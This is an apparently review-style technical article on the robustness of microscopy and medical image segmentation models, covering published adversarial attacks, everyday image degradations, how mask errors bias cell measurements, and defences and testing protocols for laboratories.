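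In a covert security test reported in *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and intercepted and altered its scans. They also trained networks to add lung cancer to a scan or remove it, and gave three radiologists 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. After learning of the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. An automatic screening model misclassified every altered scan.

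This is the strongest answer to the objection about access, but it is not evidence that attackers would use faint perturbations. Mirsky and colleagues put a visible tumour into the scan. *Jekyll* (2021), which describes a similar attack on X-rays and retinal photographs, explains that fooling the software or editing its result is not enough because a professional also examines the image.

In microscopy, often nobody examines most of the images. A drug screen can produce many thousands, so a faint perturbation would easily go unnoticed. Changing a number in the results table might also go unnoticed, and it takes far less effort. Perturbing the images gives an attacker a clear advantage only if someone later repeats the analysis, because the perturbed images would produce the false result again, whereas an edited table would not match the new results.

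Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023), in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, demonstrated this kind of fraud on brain-scan data. They set aside part of a dataset, trained a classifier on the rest, and shifted the set-aside data slightly towards the correct classes. They repeated this until they had altered the data of all 245 participants. Accuracy in distinguishing four diagnostic groups rose from about 50%, which is close to chance here, to 99%, although the altered data correlated with the original at 0.99. Other types of classifier also did much better on the altered data, so a researcher who downloaded it would have confirmed the false finding.

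Rosenblatt and colleagues altered tables of processed measurements, and they caution that changes to raw scans might be less effective. A dishonest microscopist also has simpler methods, such as discarding inconvenient images or using a longer exposure for the treated cells. Repeating the analysis would not expose those methods either, but repeating the experiment on new samples, as Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest, would guard against all of these frauds.

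### Attacks on pathology models

Within microscopy, adversarial attacks have been studied most in diagnostic pathology, though mostly on models that classify tissue rather than segment it. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked models that distinguish three types of kidney cancer. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0015, the score of a convolutional network fell from 0.960 to 0.429, and that of a vision transformer from 0.958 to 0.827. They call resistance to such attacks an urgent clinical need.

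If that budget refers to brightness from 0 to 1, it is only about 0.4 of a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, and saving the image would round the perturbation away. The attacker would have to add it inside the diagnostic program, after the image had loaded, and someone with that much access could probably change the diagnosis directly. A perturbation of one grey level or more would survive saving. The result still shows how sensitive the network is, but not that this attack is practical.

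In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed one fixed pattern, limited to changes of at most 20 grey levels, using a single pathology foundation model (a general-purpose network that turns tissue images into lists of features). The pattern lowered the accuracy of all seven foundation models they tested, including six that were not used to compute it. On tumour images from another collection, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. An attacker could prepare such a pattern in advance, without seeing the patient's slide or knowing exactly which model the hospital uses.

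The limit of 20 grey levels is two and a half times the common limit of 8, although Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They added the pattern to small tiles of tissue, whereas a pattern inserted at the camera would also have to survive any stitching, resizing and compression before it reached the model.

Their results also qualify the recommendation by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues to use vision transformers for protection, because the foundation model behind the pattern was a vision transformer. The two findings are compatible, since when Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues raised their own budget to 0.1, their main attack succeeded on 61% of images with the transformer and 64% with the convolutional network.

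*AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* describes preparations for the approval of a commercial program that analyses PD-L1, a protein that doctors use to help choose cancer treatments. The paper classes adversarial attack as a patient-safety risk that the developer must reduce as far as possible under a medical-device standard and European law. Possible targets include the result and the overlay that helps a clinician interpret it.

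All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, not real frauds. They justify security checks for diagnostic products, where patients could be harmed and an outsider could profit. In a research laboratory, an insider is the more plausible culprit, and an insider rarely needs an adversarial perturbation.

### From worst case to everyday failure

A model that withstood every change of up to 0.03 per pixel would also withstand any accident of that size. But ordinary accidents are often larger. If a lamp loses a fifth of its power, a nucleus with a brightness of 0.4 darkens by 0.08, so the guarantee does not apply. A model that fails under attack may still withstand accidents, because a fading lamp is unlikely to produce the harmful pattern used in the attack.

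The largest test of whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to corruptions used everyday photographs. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluated 76 segmentation models and compared each model's worst score under three attacks with its worst score under 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and changes in contrast. Attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 made almost every model fail completely, so the attack scores could not show which models would cope better with corruptions.

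Models varied more under attacks with a limit on total energy. Resistance to these attacks correlated positively but not strongly with resistance to corruptions. It also correlated strongly with accuracy on clean images, so part of the connection may be that better models do better on every test. The researchers concluded that improving one kind of robustness might not improve the other.

Miao, Surguladze and colleagues (2026) compared recent models in *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*. On fluorescence images of lung cancer cells with weak staining or a bright background, Cellpose's cyto3 model typically found the nuclei but not the full outlines of the cells, while Cellpose-SAM, micro-SAM and CellSAM remained accurate. If these three models share the original SAM's weakness to faint adversarial perturbations, they could be very easy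 to attack even though they cope best with poor staining.

Robustness to one accident doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In blurred regions of tissue, Miao and colleagues found that Cellpose-SAM often drew incomplete cells, while micro-SAM and Mesmer, a network designed for tissue images, did well. They judged the results by eye, but their finding about Cellpose-SAM fits the evidence that sharpening blurred images improves its masks.

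Changing the cells can matter much more than changing the microscope. In *aiSEGcell*, Schirmacher, Armagan and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net on images of mouse blood cells to find nuclei in bright-field images, which need no fluorescent stain. To test the effect of focus, they recorded 24 images of similar cells at 101 focal positions. They used a version of object F1 that has an IoU threshold of 0.6 and counts a badly drawn nucleus as one error instead of two. The score was 0.88 at the best focus and stayed above 0.80 over a range of 4.4 micrometres, roughly the radius of one of these cells.

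The same model gave useful results on human blood cells that a new operator had recorded on a different microscope, but its F1 on mouse embryonic stem cells was 0.01. An adversarial test on blood cells would not have predicted that failure, because the model had never learned to outline that kind of cell.

### How mask errors affect measurements

The effect of a mask error depends on the measurement. Suppose a nucleus has a radius of 10 pixels and uniform brightness on a black background. If the mask is one pixel too large all round, the total brightness inside it is correct, but the average is 17% too low because the mask includes background. If the mask is one pixel too small, the average is correct but the total is 19% too low. A laboratory could therefore get different answers from the same masks depending on whether it defines "intensity per cell" as the total or the average.

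Segmentation errors can also make real changes within a cell look smaller. Biologists often measure how much of a signalling protein moves from the cytoplasm into the nucleus. Suppose the brightness is 0.1 in the nucleus and 0.2 in the cytoplasm before stimulation, and 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. With a nuclear mask one pixel too large, the average nuclear brightness is measured as 0.117 before stimulation and 0.348 afterwards, so a fourfold increase appears to be only about threefold.

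Wrongly splitting or merging cells affects cell counts more than drawing their outlines inaccurately. These errors can also create apparent cell types, like the false "transitional" beta cells in the pancreas. In *Tunable PhenoCycler imaging of the murine pre-clinical tumour microenvironments*, a StarDist-based workflow sometimes failed to separate the cells lining blood vessels from the fibroblasts around them. The researchers called the combined objects "EndoFib" cells and treated them as a distinct entity. They explained how these objects arose, but someone who reused only the table of cell types could mistake them for a biological finding.

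Tracking accumulates errors over time. If a model misses each nucleus in 1% of frames at random, only 37% of the cells will have an unbroken track after 100 frames. Tracking software can bridge short gaps, but mergers are harder to repair. When two merged nuclei separate again, the program may attach the later history of one cell to the early history of the other.

### A false drug effect at the edge of a plate

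In a drug screen, cells grow in the wells of a plate. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug that has no effect, with untreated control cells in the outer columns and treated cells in the middle, and the outer wells receive 20% less light. Every nucleus is 20 pixels wide, with a central brightness of 0.4 that falls steadily to zero over a 4-pixel strip at the edge. For simplicity, suppose the model draws the outline where the brightness is 0.2.

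In the middle of the plate, the outline has the correct radius of 10 pixels. In the outer wells, the central brightness is 0.32 and the edge is less steep, so the brightness reaches 0.2 at a radius of 9.5 pixels. The control nuclei therefore appear 10% smaller in area than they are, since (9.5/10)² = 0.90, and the drug appears to enlarge nuclei by 11%. Faint nuclei with a normal central brightness between 0.20 and 0.25 disappear from the outer wells, so the drug also appears to increase the number of cells.

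Random errors affect the comparison much less. Suppose true nuclear areas have a standard deviation of 25% of the mean. With 1,000 nuclei in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.1%. If each mask also has an independent area error with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error rises only to 1.2%. The 10% lighting error is nearly nine times the original standard error. With 10,000 nuclei per group, it is 28 times the standard error, so collecting more cells makes the false effect look more certain.

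Assigning treatments to wells at random would turn the lighting error into extra variation between wells, which more cells per well would not remove. If lighting typically shifts a well's average area by 5%, and each group has eight wells, lighting alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of 2.5%.

Neural networks don't draw outlines at a fixed brightness, and many programs rescale each image first. Rescaling can correct a uniformly dim image, but not a brightness gradient within an image. In the Duke results, cyto3 made a comparable error, often reducing whole cells in the poorer images to little more than their nuclei. If one treatment group had weaker staining, cyto3 could make its cells look much smaller.

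The treatment itself can also cause a biased error. Schirmacher and colleagues tested their original model on images containing both blood stem cells and megakaryocytes, the very large cells that produce platelets. Its average IoU was 0.38 for the small nuclei and 0.02 for the large ones. If a drug turned stem cells into megakaryocytes, then even under perfect lighting this model's output would make it look as if the drug had killed them.

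### Random mask errors and cell types

Random errors do more harm when an analysis sorts cells into types. Bruhns and colleagues simulated mask errors in one patient's liver tissue. Overall protein levels changed only slightly, and a classifier could barely distinguish the original measurements from the altered ones. But at an object F1 of 0.90, which they consider typical of the best current models, 12% of cells were assigned a different type. Nearly 5% changed lineage, for example from an immune cell to a cell of the liver tissue itself.

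Counts of rare cell types are especially vulnerable. At the same F1, 2% of CD4 T cells, a common immune cell, were misclassified as regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses. If a tissue had 10,000 CD4 T cells and 500 regulatory ones, this would add 200 false regulatory cells, a 40% increase before subtracting any regulatory cells misclassified as CD4 T cells. Random errors in the masks can therefore consistently bias the measured composition of a tissue. Bruhns and colleagues give the example of a test that uses counts of three immune cell types to predict who will benefit from immunotherapy, where wrong counts could deny a patient a useful treatment.

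Even masks with a perfect F1 score caused changes, because the IoU threshold for a match was only 0.5. Bruhns and colleagues compared each cell's nearest neighbours (the cells with the most similar protein levels) before and after altering the masks, and found that the two sets overlapped by less than half. The study's quality checks removed wrongly merged cells, so it probably understates the harm from mergers.

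### Six models on the same tissue

Miao and colleagues ran six models on the same eight regions of human intestine instead of simulating errors. The sixth, InstanSeg, is a fast method that, like Mesmer, has been adapted to tissue images. The researchers used each model's masks to measure more than 40 proteins per cell, grouped similar cells into clusters, and labelled the 251 clusters by hand. They called a cluster mixed if no cell type made up more than 90% of it.

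| Model | Cells found | Mean area (pixels) | Share in mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellpose cyto3 | 194,384 | 396 | 19% |
| CellSAM | 240,912 | 390 | 20% |
| InstanSeg | 244,754 | 331 | 24% |
| micro-SAM | 245,350 | 365 | 26% |
| Cellpose-SAM | 228,002 | 371 | 31% |
| Mesmer | 207,884 | 525 | 41% |

The highest cell count was 26% above the lowest, and Mesmer's average mask was 59% larger than InstanSeg's. Larger masks probably collect more light from neighbouring cells, which would explain why Mesmer had the largest share in mixed clusters.

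The choice of model also determined which cell types appeared as clusters. All six models produced clean clusters for 14 of the 20 types. Only Mesmer's masks yielded a separate cluster of interstitial cells of Cajal, rare cells that help control intestinal movement. Only CellSAM and InstanSeg yielded one for dendritic cells, which activate other immune cells. None yielded a cluster of natural killer cells, although experts had identified some in the same tissue.

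These figures don't show which model is best. Cyto3 had the smallest share of cells in mixed clusters, but it missed many cells in muscle and connective tissue, and leaving out difficult cells can make the remaining clusters look cleaner. After Miao and colleagues subdivided the mixed clusters in one region, Mesmer came closest to the experts' proportions of intestinal lining cells. But the experts worked from masks made by another program, Cytokit, which drew cells even larger than Mesmer's, so the comparison may favour models that draw large cells.

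The study also had no treated and control groups. If every sample goes through the same model, an error that affects them all equally may cancel out when groups are compared. Cyto3's missed cells would not cancel out if one group had more muscle or dimmer nuclei. *Unlocking the full potential of spatial omics in plants*, a review of methods that map molecules in tissue, similarly reports that no segmentation method for maps of gene activity works reliably across all tissues and research questions.

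### When mask errors matter less

Some measurements are not very sensitive to imperfect masks. In knee MRI, researchers combined several reconstruction networks with several segmentation networks to measure T2, a signal property that reflects the condition of cartilage. Heckel and colleagues report that the networks differed in performance but had little effect on the average T2 of each cartilage region. This result was surprising, and later work repeated it. Averaging over a whole region probably helps, because edge pixels make up only a small part of it. They make up a larger share of a small nucleus, so averaging helps much less there.

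Schirmacher and colleagues nevertheless found that their single-cell analysis tolerated some segmentation error. They followed a signalling protein in 458 living mouse blood cells for up to 23 hours and sorted each cell's response into one of four types, such as oscillating or sustained. They classified the responses once with masks from a fluorescent nuclear marker and once with their model's masks. The model's F1 was only 0.66, yet 81% of the cells kept the same response type. Agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across the four types, so the errors were not concentrated in one type.

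Among the human cells recorded on the new microscope, overall agreement was also 81%, but only 36% of the cells with a transient response kept that label. Small differences in their signal curves had moved many of them across the cut-off for counting a signal as back at its starting level. An average over the curves would hardly have shifted, but the number of transient responders could have changed considerably.

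## What makes segmentation more robust

Training can target either typical or worst-case degradation. Let T(x, c) be the image x after a corruption with randomly chosen settings c. Training on corrupted images looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

the average over x, y and c of L(θ, T(x, c), y).

Adversarial training replaces the random corruption with the most harmful perturbation in the budget and minimises

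the average over x and y of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Adding noise or blur to a training image takes almost no computation, but searching for the most harmful perturbation takes a lot. A seven-step search needs seven extra gradient computations for every model update, so training takes about eight times as long.

### Training on degraded images

One annotated image can yield any number of degraded training images, all with the same correct mask. Chai and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of noise levels, and the networks worked across a range of them. Cellpose-SAM's developers varied noise as well as resolution, cell size and the order of the colour channels. They also added blur, either equal in all directions or stronger in one.

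Miao and colleagues found that the resulting model tolerates poor staining well in fluorescence images of lung cancer cells. The artificial noise may not be the only reason, since micro-SAM and CellSAM also performed well, and all three models started from an encoder trained on millions of photographs.

Training on one kind of blur doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Cellpose-SAM was trained on artificially blurred images but still struggled with blurred tissue, perhaps because artificial blur lacks the out-of-focus haze of a thick specimen.

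A laboratory can also continue training a model on its own images, which already contain the kind of degradation the model needs to handle. Miao and colleagues retrained Cellpose-SAM on images of unstained lung cancer cells, using masks that experts had corrected. The retrained model found several cells that the original had missed. Its scores were consistently higher, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The main drawback of this approach is the time experts spend correcting masks.

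### Restoring the image first

A second network can clean the image before it reaches an unchanged segmentation model. *Cellpose3* (Stringer and Pachitariu, 2025) trained such a network to produce images that Cellpose segments well. During training, each degraded image passed through the restoration network and then through an existing Cellpose model. The training updated only the restoration network, using the error in Cellpose's predicted flow vectors and cell probabilities.

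Denoisers are usually trained to reproduce the clean pixel values. In Stringer and Pachitariu's tests, denoisers trained this way sometimes blurred or removed the boundaries between cells. A boundary covers few pixels, so losing it adds little to the average pixel error, even if the segmentation then merges two cells. For nuclei, training on pixel values worked about as well as training on segmentation error, perhaps because nuclei have simpler shapes.

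The method was tested on 68 images, each with enough noise added to roughly halve the threat score at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Restoration recovered more of the loss than did two established denoisers that learn from the noisy image alone, both of which made segmentation worse on some images. Restoration also improved StarDist's masks, although the restoration network had been trained only with Cellpose.

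Restoration also beat a Cellpose model retrained directly on noisy images. This doesn't prove that restoration is inherently better than training on noise, because the restoration networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 500 for the retrained Cellpose, and the restoration approach used two networks instead of one.

The restoration method also worked on real noise. Stringer and Pachitariu tested it on images of fruit-fly wing cells and beetle nuclei that other researchers had recorded at four laser powers. They used Cellpose's masks of the brightest images as the reference, and restoring the dimmer images brought their masks closer to it.

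A restoration network can add structures that were not in the specimen. Stringer and Pachitariu checked for added cells by counting false positives, and found about as many in the restored images as in the noisy ones. This check would not detect added texture or altered brightness inside a real cell, so they recommend using the restored image only to find the cells, and measuring brightness on the original whenever possible.

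The restoration network adds little computing time, processing about 210 images of 224 × 224 pixels per second on a consumer graphics card. But it handles only the degradations it was trained on: photon noise, low resolution, and simple symmetrical blur with a standard deviation of up to a third of a cell's diameter. The researchers warn that images of deep tissue may need a new model trained on more complex blur.

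Older denoisers need no training. *Artificial-intelligence-driven segmentation and analysis of microbial cells* cleaned noisy images with BM3D, which groups similar patches of an image and filters them together. The two smaller versions of SAM then found many more cells. The largest version had already found most of them in the noisy images, so it had less room to improve.

### Adversarial training on medical images

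Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, combined adversarial training with a network designed to rely less on fine diagonal detail. They tested it on CT scans of lung nodules, liver MRI and thyroid ultrasound. For the lung nodules, the Dice scores in percent were:

| Model | Clean | PGD, limit on largest change | PGD, limit on total energy |
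|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7 | 37.6 | 76.9 |
| U-Net, adversarial training | not reported | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| Wavelet network | 87.3 | 69.5 | 82.2 |
| Wavelet network, adversarial training | not reported | 87.1 | 87.2 |

Adversarial training more than doubled the U-Net's score under the first attack and probably didn't reduce its accuracy on clean images much. An attack should not improve the masks, so the adversarially trained U-Net presumably scored at least 83.7% on clean images, at most 3 points below the ordinary one. Adversarial training lowered the clean-image accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' medical classifiers by 2 to 12 points.

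The result in the last row of the table looks too good, because the adversarially trained wavelet network under attack scored within 0.2 points of the ordinary version's clean score. Gu and colleagues and Halmosi and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models of street scenes, which lost far more. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of their perturbations or the number of steps, so their attack may have been small or weak. They also used plain PGD, which wastes much of the attack on pixels that are already misclassified.

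Adversarial training gives no direct protection against changes outside its perturbation budget. For example, if two nuclei with a brightness of 0.4 lie five pixels apart, a blur of 2 pixels brightens the middle of the gap by about 0.08, nearly three times the usual budget of 0.03 per pixel. Some protection may still carry over, as it did for all but one of Mouton and colleagues' datasets.

Adversarial training could instead search for the worst case over realistic settings, such as the width of a blur or the slope of a lighting gradient. With only a few settings, trying ten random combinations and training on the worst might be enough. This would target accidental image degradation more directly but leave the model vulnerable to pixelwise attacks.

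### Noise and wavelets inside the network

The wavelet network of Lu and colleagues splits an image into four half-size images. For each 2 × 2 block of pixels with values a, b, c and d (a and b in the top row), one half-size image holds the sum (a + b + c + d)/2. Two others hold the differences between columns and between rows, and the last holds the diagonal difference (a − b − c + d)/2. The network keeps the sum image, learns how much weight to give the column and row differences, and sets the diagonal differences to zero before reassembling the image.

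The filter removes a chequerboard pattern and leaves a smooth lighting gradient almost unchanged. If noise is independent at each pixel, the filter removes a quarter of its energy, which leaves 87% of its amplitude. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole perturbation into the three parts of the image that it keeps. The network also adds features from the unfiltered image before the main U-Net, so even diagonal patterns can still reach it.

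The rest of the design may matter more than the wavelets. Lu and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested them on thyroid ultrasound. Under a PGD attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, the baseline's Dice score was 40.6%. Long, thin filters that gather context along rows and columns raised it to 50.2%, random noise added to the network's internal features during training raised it to 62.8%, and the wavelet step raised it to 65.4%. The wavelets therefore account for about a tenth of the improvement, though the components might have contributed differently in another order.

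On the lung nodules, stronger internal noise made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and Lu and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.03 as a compromise. The wavelet step adds less than 5% to the computation. They did not test the network on ordinary blur, lighting changes or microscope images.

### Context from the whole image

*Non-Local Context Encoder* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier attempt to build robustness into a network, using the regular layout of the body. Its module takes the features at each position and adds a mixture of features from the whole image, giving more weight to similar positions. It then uses a summary of the image to strengthen or weaken each type of feature. If an attack disturbs one part of a lung, information from the rest of that lung and from the other one can help correct the mask.

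He and colleagues attacked their network with changes of up to 32 grey levels, four times the common limit of 8. Its Dice score fell from 0.971 to 0.963 on chest X-rays, but from 0.907 to 0.801 on photographs of skin lesions. They attribute the larger drop to the lack of context in skin images, since a lesion can have almost any shape and position. Nuclei scattered across a slide resemble skin lesions more than lungs in this respect, so the module would probably help less with segmenting them.

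These results may also overstate the network's robustness, because the attack treated every pixel equally at every step, which was the less effective method in Ozbulak and colleagues' tests.

Results from later models also suggest that context is not enough to make segmentation robust. SAM's encoder combines information from distant parts of an image, yet Croce and Hein removed most of its ability to outline objects by changing each pixel by one grey level. Architecture may matter less than training data for ordinary variation as well. When Stringer and Pachitariu replaced Cellpose's U-Net with a transformer, accuracy on clean images from nine datasets barely changed. All the models they tested did poorly on kinds of images absent from their training data.

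### Attacking a denoiser

A denoiser can look like a good defence if the attacker does not account for it. In *DAPAS*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to remove random noise from everyday photographs and placed it in front of DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model. On clean photographs, the denoiser lowered the mean IoU only from 78.4% to about 76.3%. An iterated attack with a limit of 0.032 per pixel reduced the unprotected model's mean IoU to 10.3%. With the denoiser, the score recovered to as much as 68% of its clean value.

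The denoiser helped much less against a single-step attack of the same size, raising the mean IoU from 38.0% to at most 43.4%. An iterated attack does more damage to the model it targets, but its perturbation may depend so closely on that model's gradients that any preprocessing disrupts it. Cho and colleagues computed all their perturbations for DeepLabV3+ alone, without accounting for the denoiser.

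An attacker who has the denoiser can treat the two networks as one. If d is the denoiser and f is the segmentation model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL(f(d(x))) = Jᵀg,

where g is the gradient with respect to the denoised image and J describes how each denoised pixel responds to each input pixel. Cellpose3's training already sends the segmentation error back through Cellpose and into the restoration network. An attack would carry the same calculation one step further, to the pixels of the original image.

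If J were zero, the denoiser would block every small change, including the faint differences that separate one cell from the next. A useful denoiser therefore has to respond to some small changes, and the attacker can search among them. Jain and colleagues' earlier work on denoisers showed that the attack can even make a denoiser add noise. Denoising remains just as useful against accidental noise, which doesn't adapt to the denoiser.

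### What a guarantee covers

An attack can show that a model fails, but it can't prove that the model is robust. Methods that prove robustness exactly can't yet handle networks as large as those used for segmentation. The alternatives rely on repeated random trials, and their guarantees cover either very small perturbations or random ones.

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and gives every pixel its most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a pixel gets the same label in at least a fraction τ of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

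r = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

can change the pixel's most common label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0.67 for τ = 0.75 and 1.64 for τ = 0.95. Because the fraction comes from a limited number of trials, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. Pixels without enough agreement get no guarantee.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, compared their own method with two versions of smoothing on 200 photographs of street scenes. The second version reduces the number of uncertified pixels by falling back on broader classes, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". The percentages of pixels left without a guarantee were:

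| Noise σ | Agreement τ | Radius r | Smoothing | Smoothing with broader classes | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26 | 15 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39 | 28 | 0.076 |

Even the largest radius, 0.82, is small. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 256 × 256 greyscale image, changes each pixel by 0.0032, which is less than one grey level out of 255. Attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.03, which permits a perturbation of length 7.7. With τ = 0.95, guaranteeing a label against perturbations of that length would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.7, nearly five times the range from black to white.

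The noise is a particular problem in fluorescence microscopy. Jain and colleagues' nucleus images had an average brightness of about 0.055, so even the weaker noise in the table is more than four times as strong as the average signal. The guarantee also applies to the combined vote across the noisy copies, which can be stable but wrong when those copies are unrecognisable. A model that separates only nucleus from background has no useful broader class to fall back on.

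The method of Hashemi and colleagues leaves far fewer pixels uncertified because its guarantee is weaker. It draws random perturbations from a chosen set, runs the model on each, and calculates a range for every class score at every pixel from the results. A pixel counts as robust if its original class's range lies entirely above every other class's range. With 8,000 draws to set the size of these ranges, the method gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new random draws will leave all certified labels unchanged.

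This took an average of 5.6 minutes per image for a U-Net that outlines lungs in 512 × 512 chest X-rays, and 9.8 minutes for one that segments retinal blood vessels. In the street-scene comparison, the guarantee was based on fewer draws and covered 99% of them, not 99.9%.

A guarantee for random perturbations gives little assurance against attacks on individual pixels. If a score responds linearly to 65,536 pixels, 99.9% of random perturbations of a given length lower it by less than about 1.2% of the drop caused by the worst perturbation of that length. Harmful perturbations are so rare that random sampling will almost never find them.

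For accidental perturbations, random draws are more useful. Hashemi and colleagues describe a perturbation as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, as in the structured perturbations δ = Bc. If the patterns came from a microscope's recorded lighting and the weights followed their usual variation, the guarantee would cover most of the lighting the microscope produces.

The guarantee would also need to apply to cells instead of pixels. In a 256 × 256 image, 0.07% of the pixels is only about 46, but that is enough to leave nine five-pixel gaps between touching nuclei undecided. Applying the same statistics directly to the change in cell count could avoid this problem.

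### Flagging objects that change

A laboratory that can't prevent segmentation errors can still look for masks that change when the image is perturbed and have a person check them, as Jain and colleagues proposed for StarDist. Most of the masks they flagged had real errors. They perturbed the images with polynomial patterns, but one could also use realistic changes in noise, focus or lighting.

Running the model repeatedly can take a long time. Cellpose-SAM needed 16 minutes to process Miao and colleagues' eight tissue regions, each about 10,000 × 10,000 pixels. Repeating this for 280 patterns, as Jain and colleagues did on much smaller images, would take about 75 hours, while 20 patterns would take just over 5 hours. If the test flagged 1% of the 228,000 cells and a person spent five seconds on each flagged cell, the checking would take another 3 hours.

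Flagging finds only masks that change. Cyto3 often outlined only a cell's nucleus, and a bright nucleus has a sharp edge that a slight change in lighting would barely move. Such a mask could be stable and still cover less than half of the cell. An attacker who knew the test patterns could also search for a wrong mask that stays the same under all of them.

### Testing a model on a laboratory's own images

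A laboratory can test most ordinary degradations without drawing masks by hand. It photographs the same field once under good conditions and again with less light or slightly out of focus, then compares the model's masks for the two images. Taking the dim image first limits bleaching. Stringer and Pachitariu made a similar comparison with neurons in living mice by recording 300 frames and treating their average as the clean image. An average of four frames has about 8.7 times as much random noise.

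If the reference mask comes from the model under test, the comparison measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that misses the same dim cells in the original and perturbed images would get a perfect score. Hand-drawn masks for a few images would reveal such errors, and those images should include every treatment group, since a drug can change the cells' size or brightness.

The scores should include object F1 at two IoU thresholds, the cell count and the quantity the study will measure. For a drug screen, one can divide untreated wells into two groups at random and apply the plate's usual lighting differences to one group. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is a false drug effect. A 2% difference in nuclear area might be acceptable if the drug's real effect is about 20%, but not if it is 3%.

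Artificially altered images can cover more combinations of noise, blur and lighting than a laboratory has time to photograph. The laboratory first measures how much each of these three properties normally varies, then draws settings at random from those ranges. If 299 independent draws on one image cause no failure, such as a cell count that is off by more than 5%, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such draws would cause a failure on that image.

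Testing more random perturbations of each image can't make up for testing too few images. If all 20 images in a test pass, the failure rate among similar images could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 59 images and no failures, that upper limit falls below 5%. The images should come from different days and specimens, because 59 crops from one slide share staining and focus.

The computing time is modest. Running 299 draws on each of 59 images of 256 × 256 pixels means processing about 1.2 billion pixels. At the speeds that Miao and colleagues measured on one graphics card, this would take Cellpose-SAM about 23 minutes and CellSAM nearly 12 hours.

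A laboratory can then search the same ranges for the most harmful combination, and someone with programming experience can add a pixelwise attack. Good results in these tests support different claims:

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The same fields at several light levels | The masks are stable over this range for these cells and this microscope | The model makes the same errors in every image |
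| Random draws from measured ranges | Failures are rare under the usual variation | A rare combination causes a serious error |
| A search within the measured ranges | No harmful combination is easy to find | A longer search finds one |
| A pixelwise attack with access to the model | The model withstood this attack | A stronger attack succeeds |

A bad result is more conclusive than a good one. If just one realistic combination of perturbations makes the model merge a tenth of the nuclei, that shows the model can fail in normal use, although not how often it will. A pixelwise attack that has the same effect shows only that someone could cause the failure deliberately.

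The results apply to one version of the software. According to the Cellpose release notes, the June 2026 version of Cellpose-SAM produces fewer spurious masks in low-contrast regions than the previous one. A laboratory that upgraded mid-study could therefore see its cell counts fall in dim images even if the cells had not changed. It would need to repeat the test and reprocess the earlier images with the new version.
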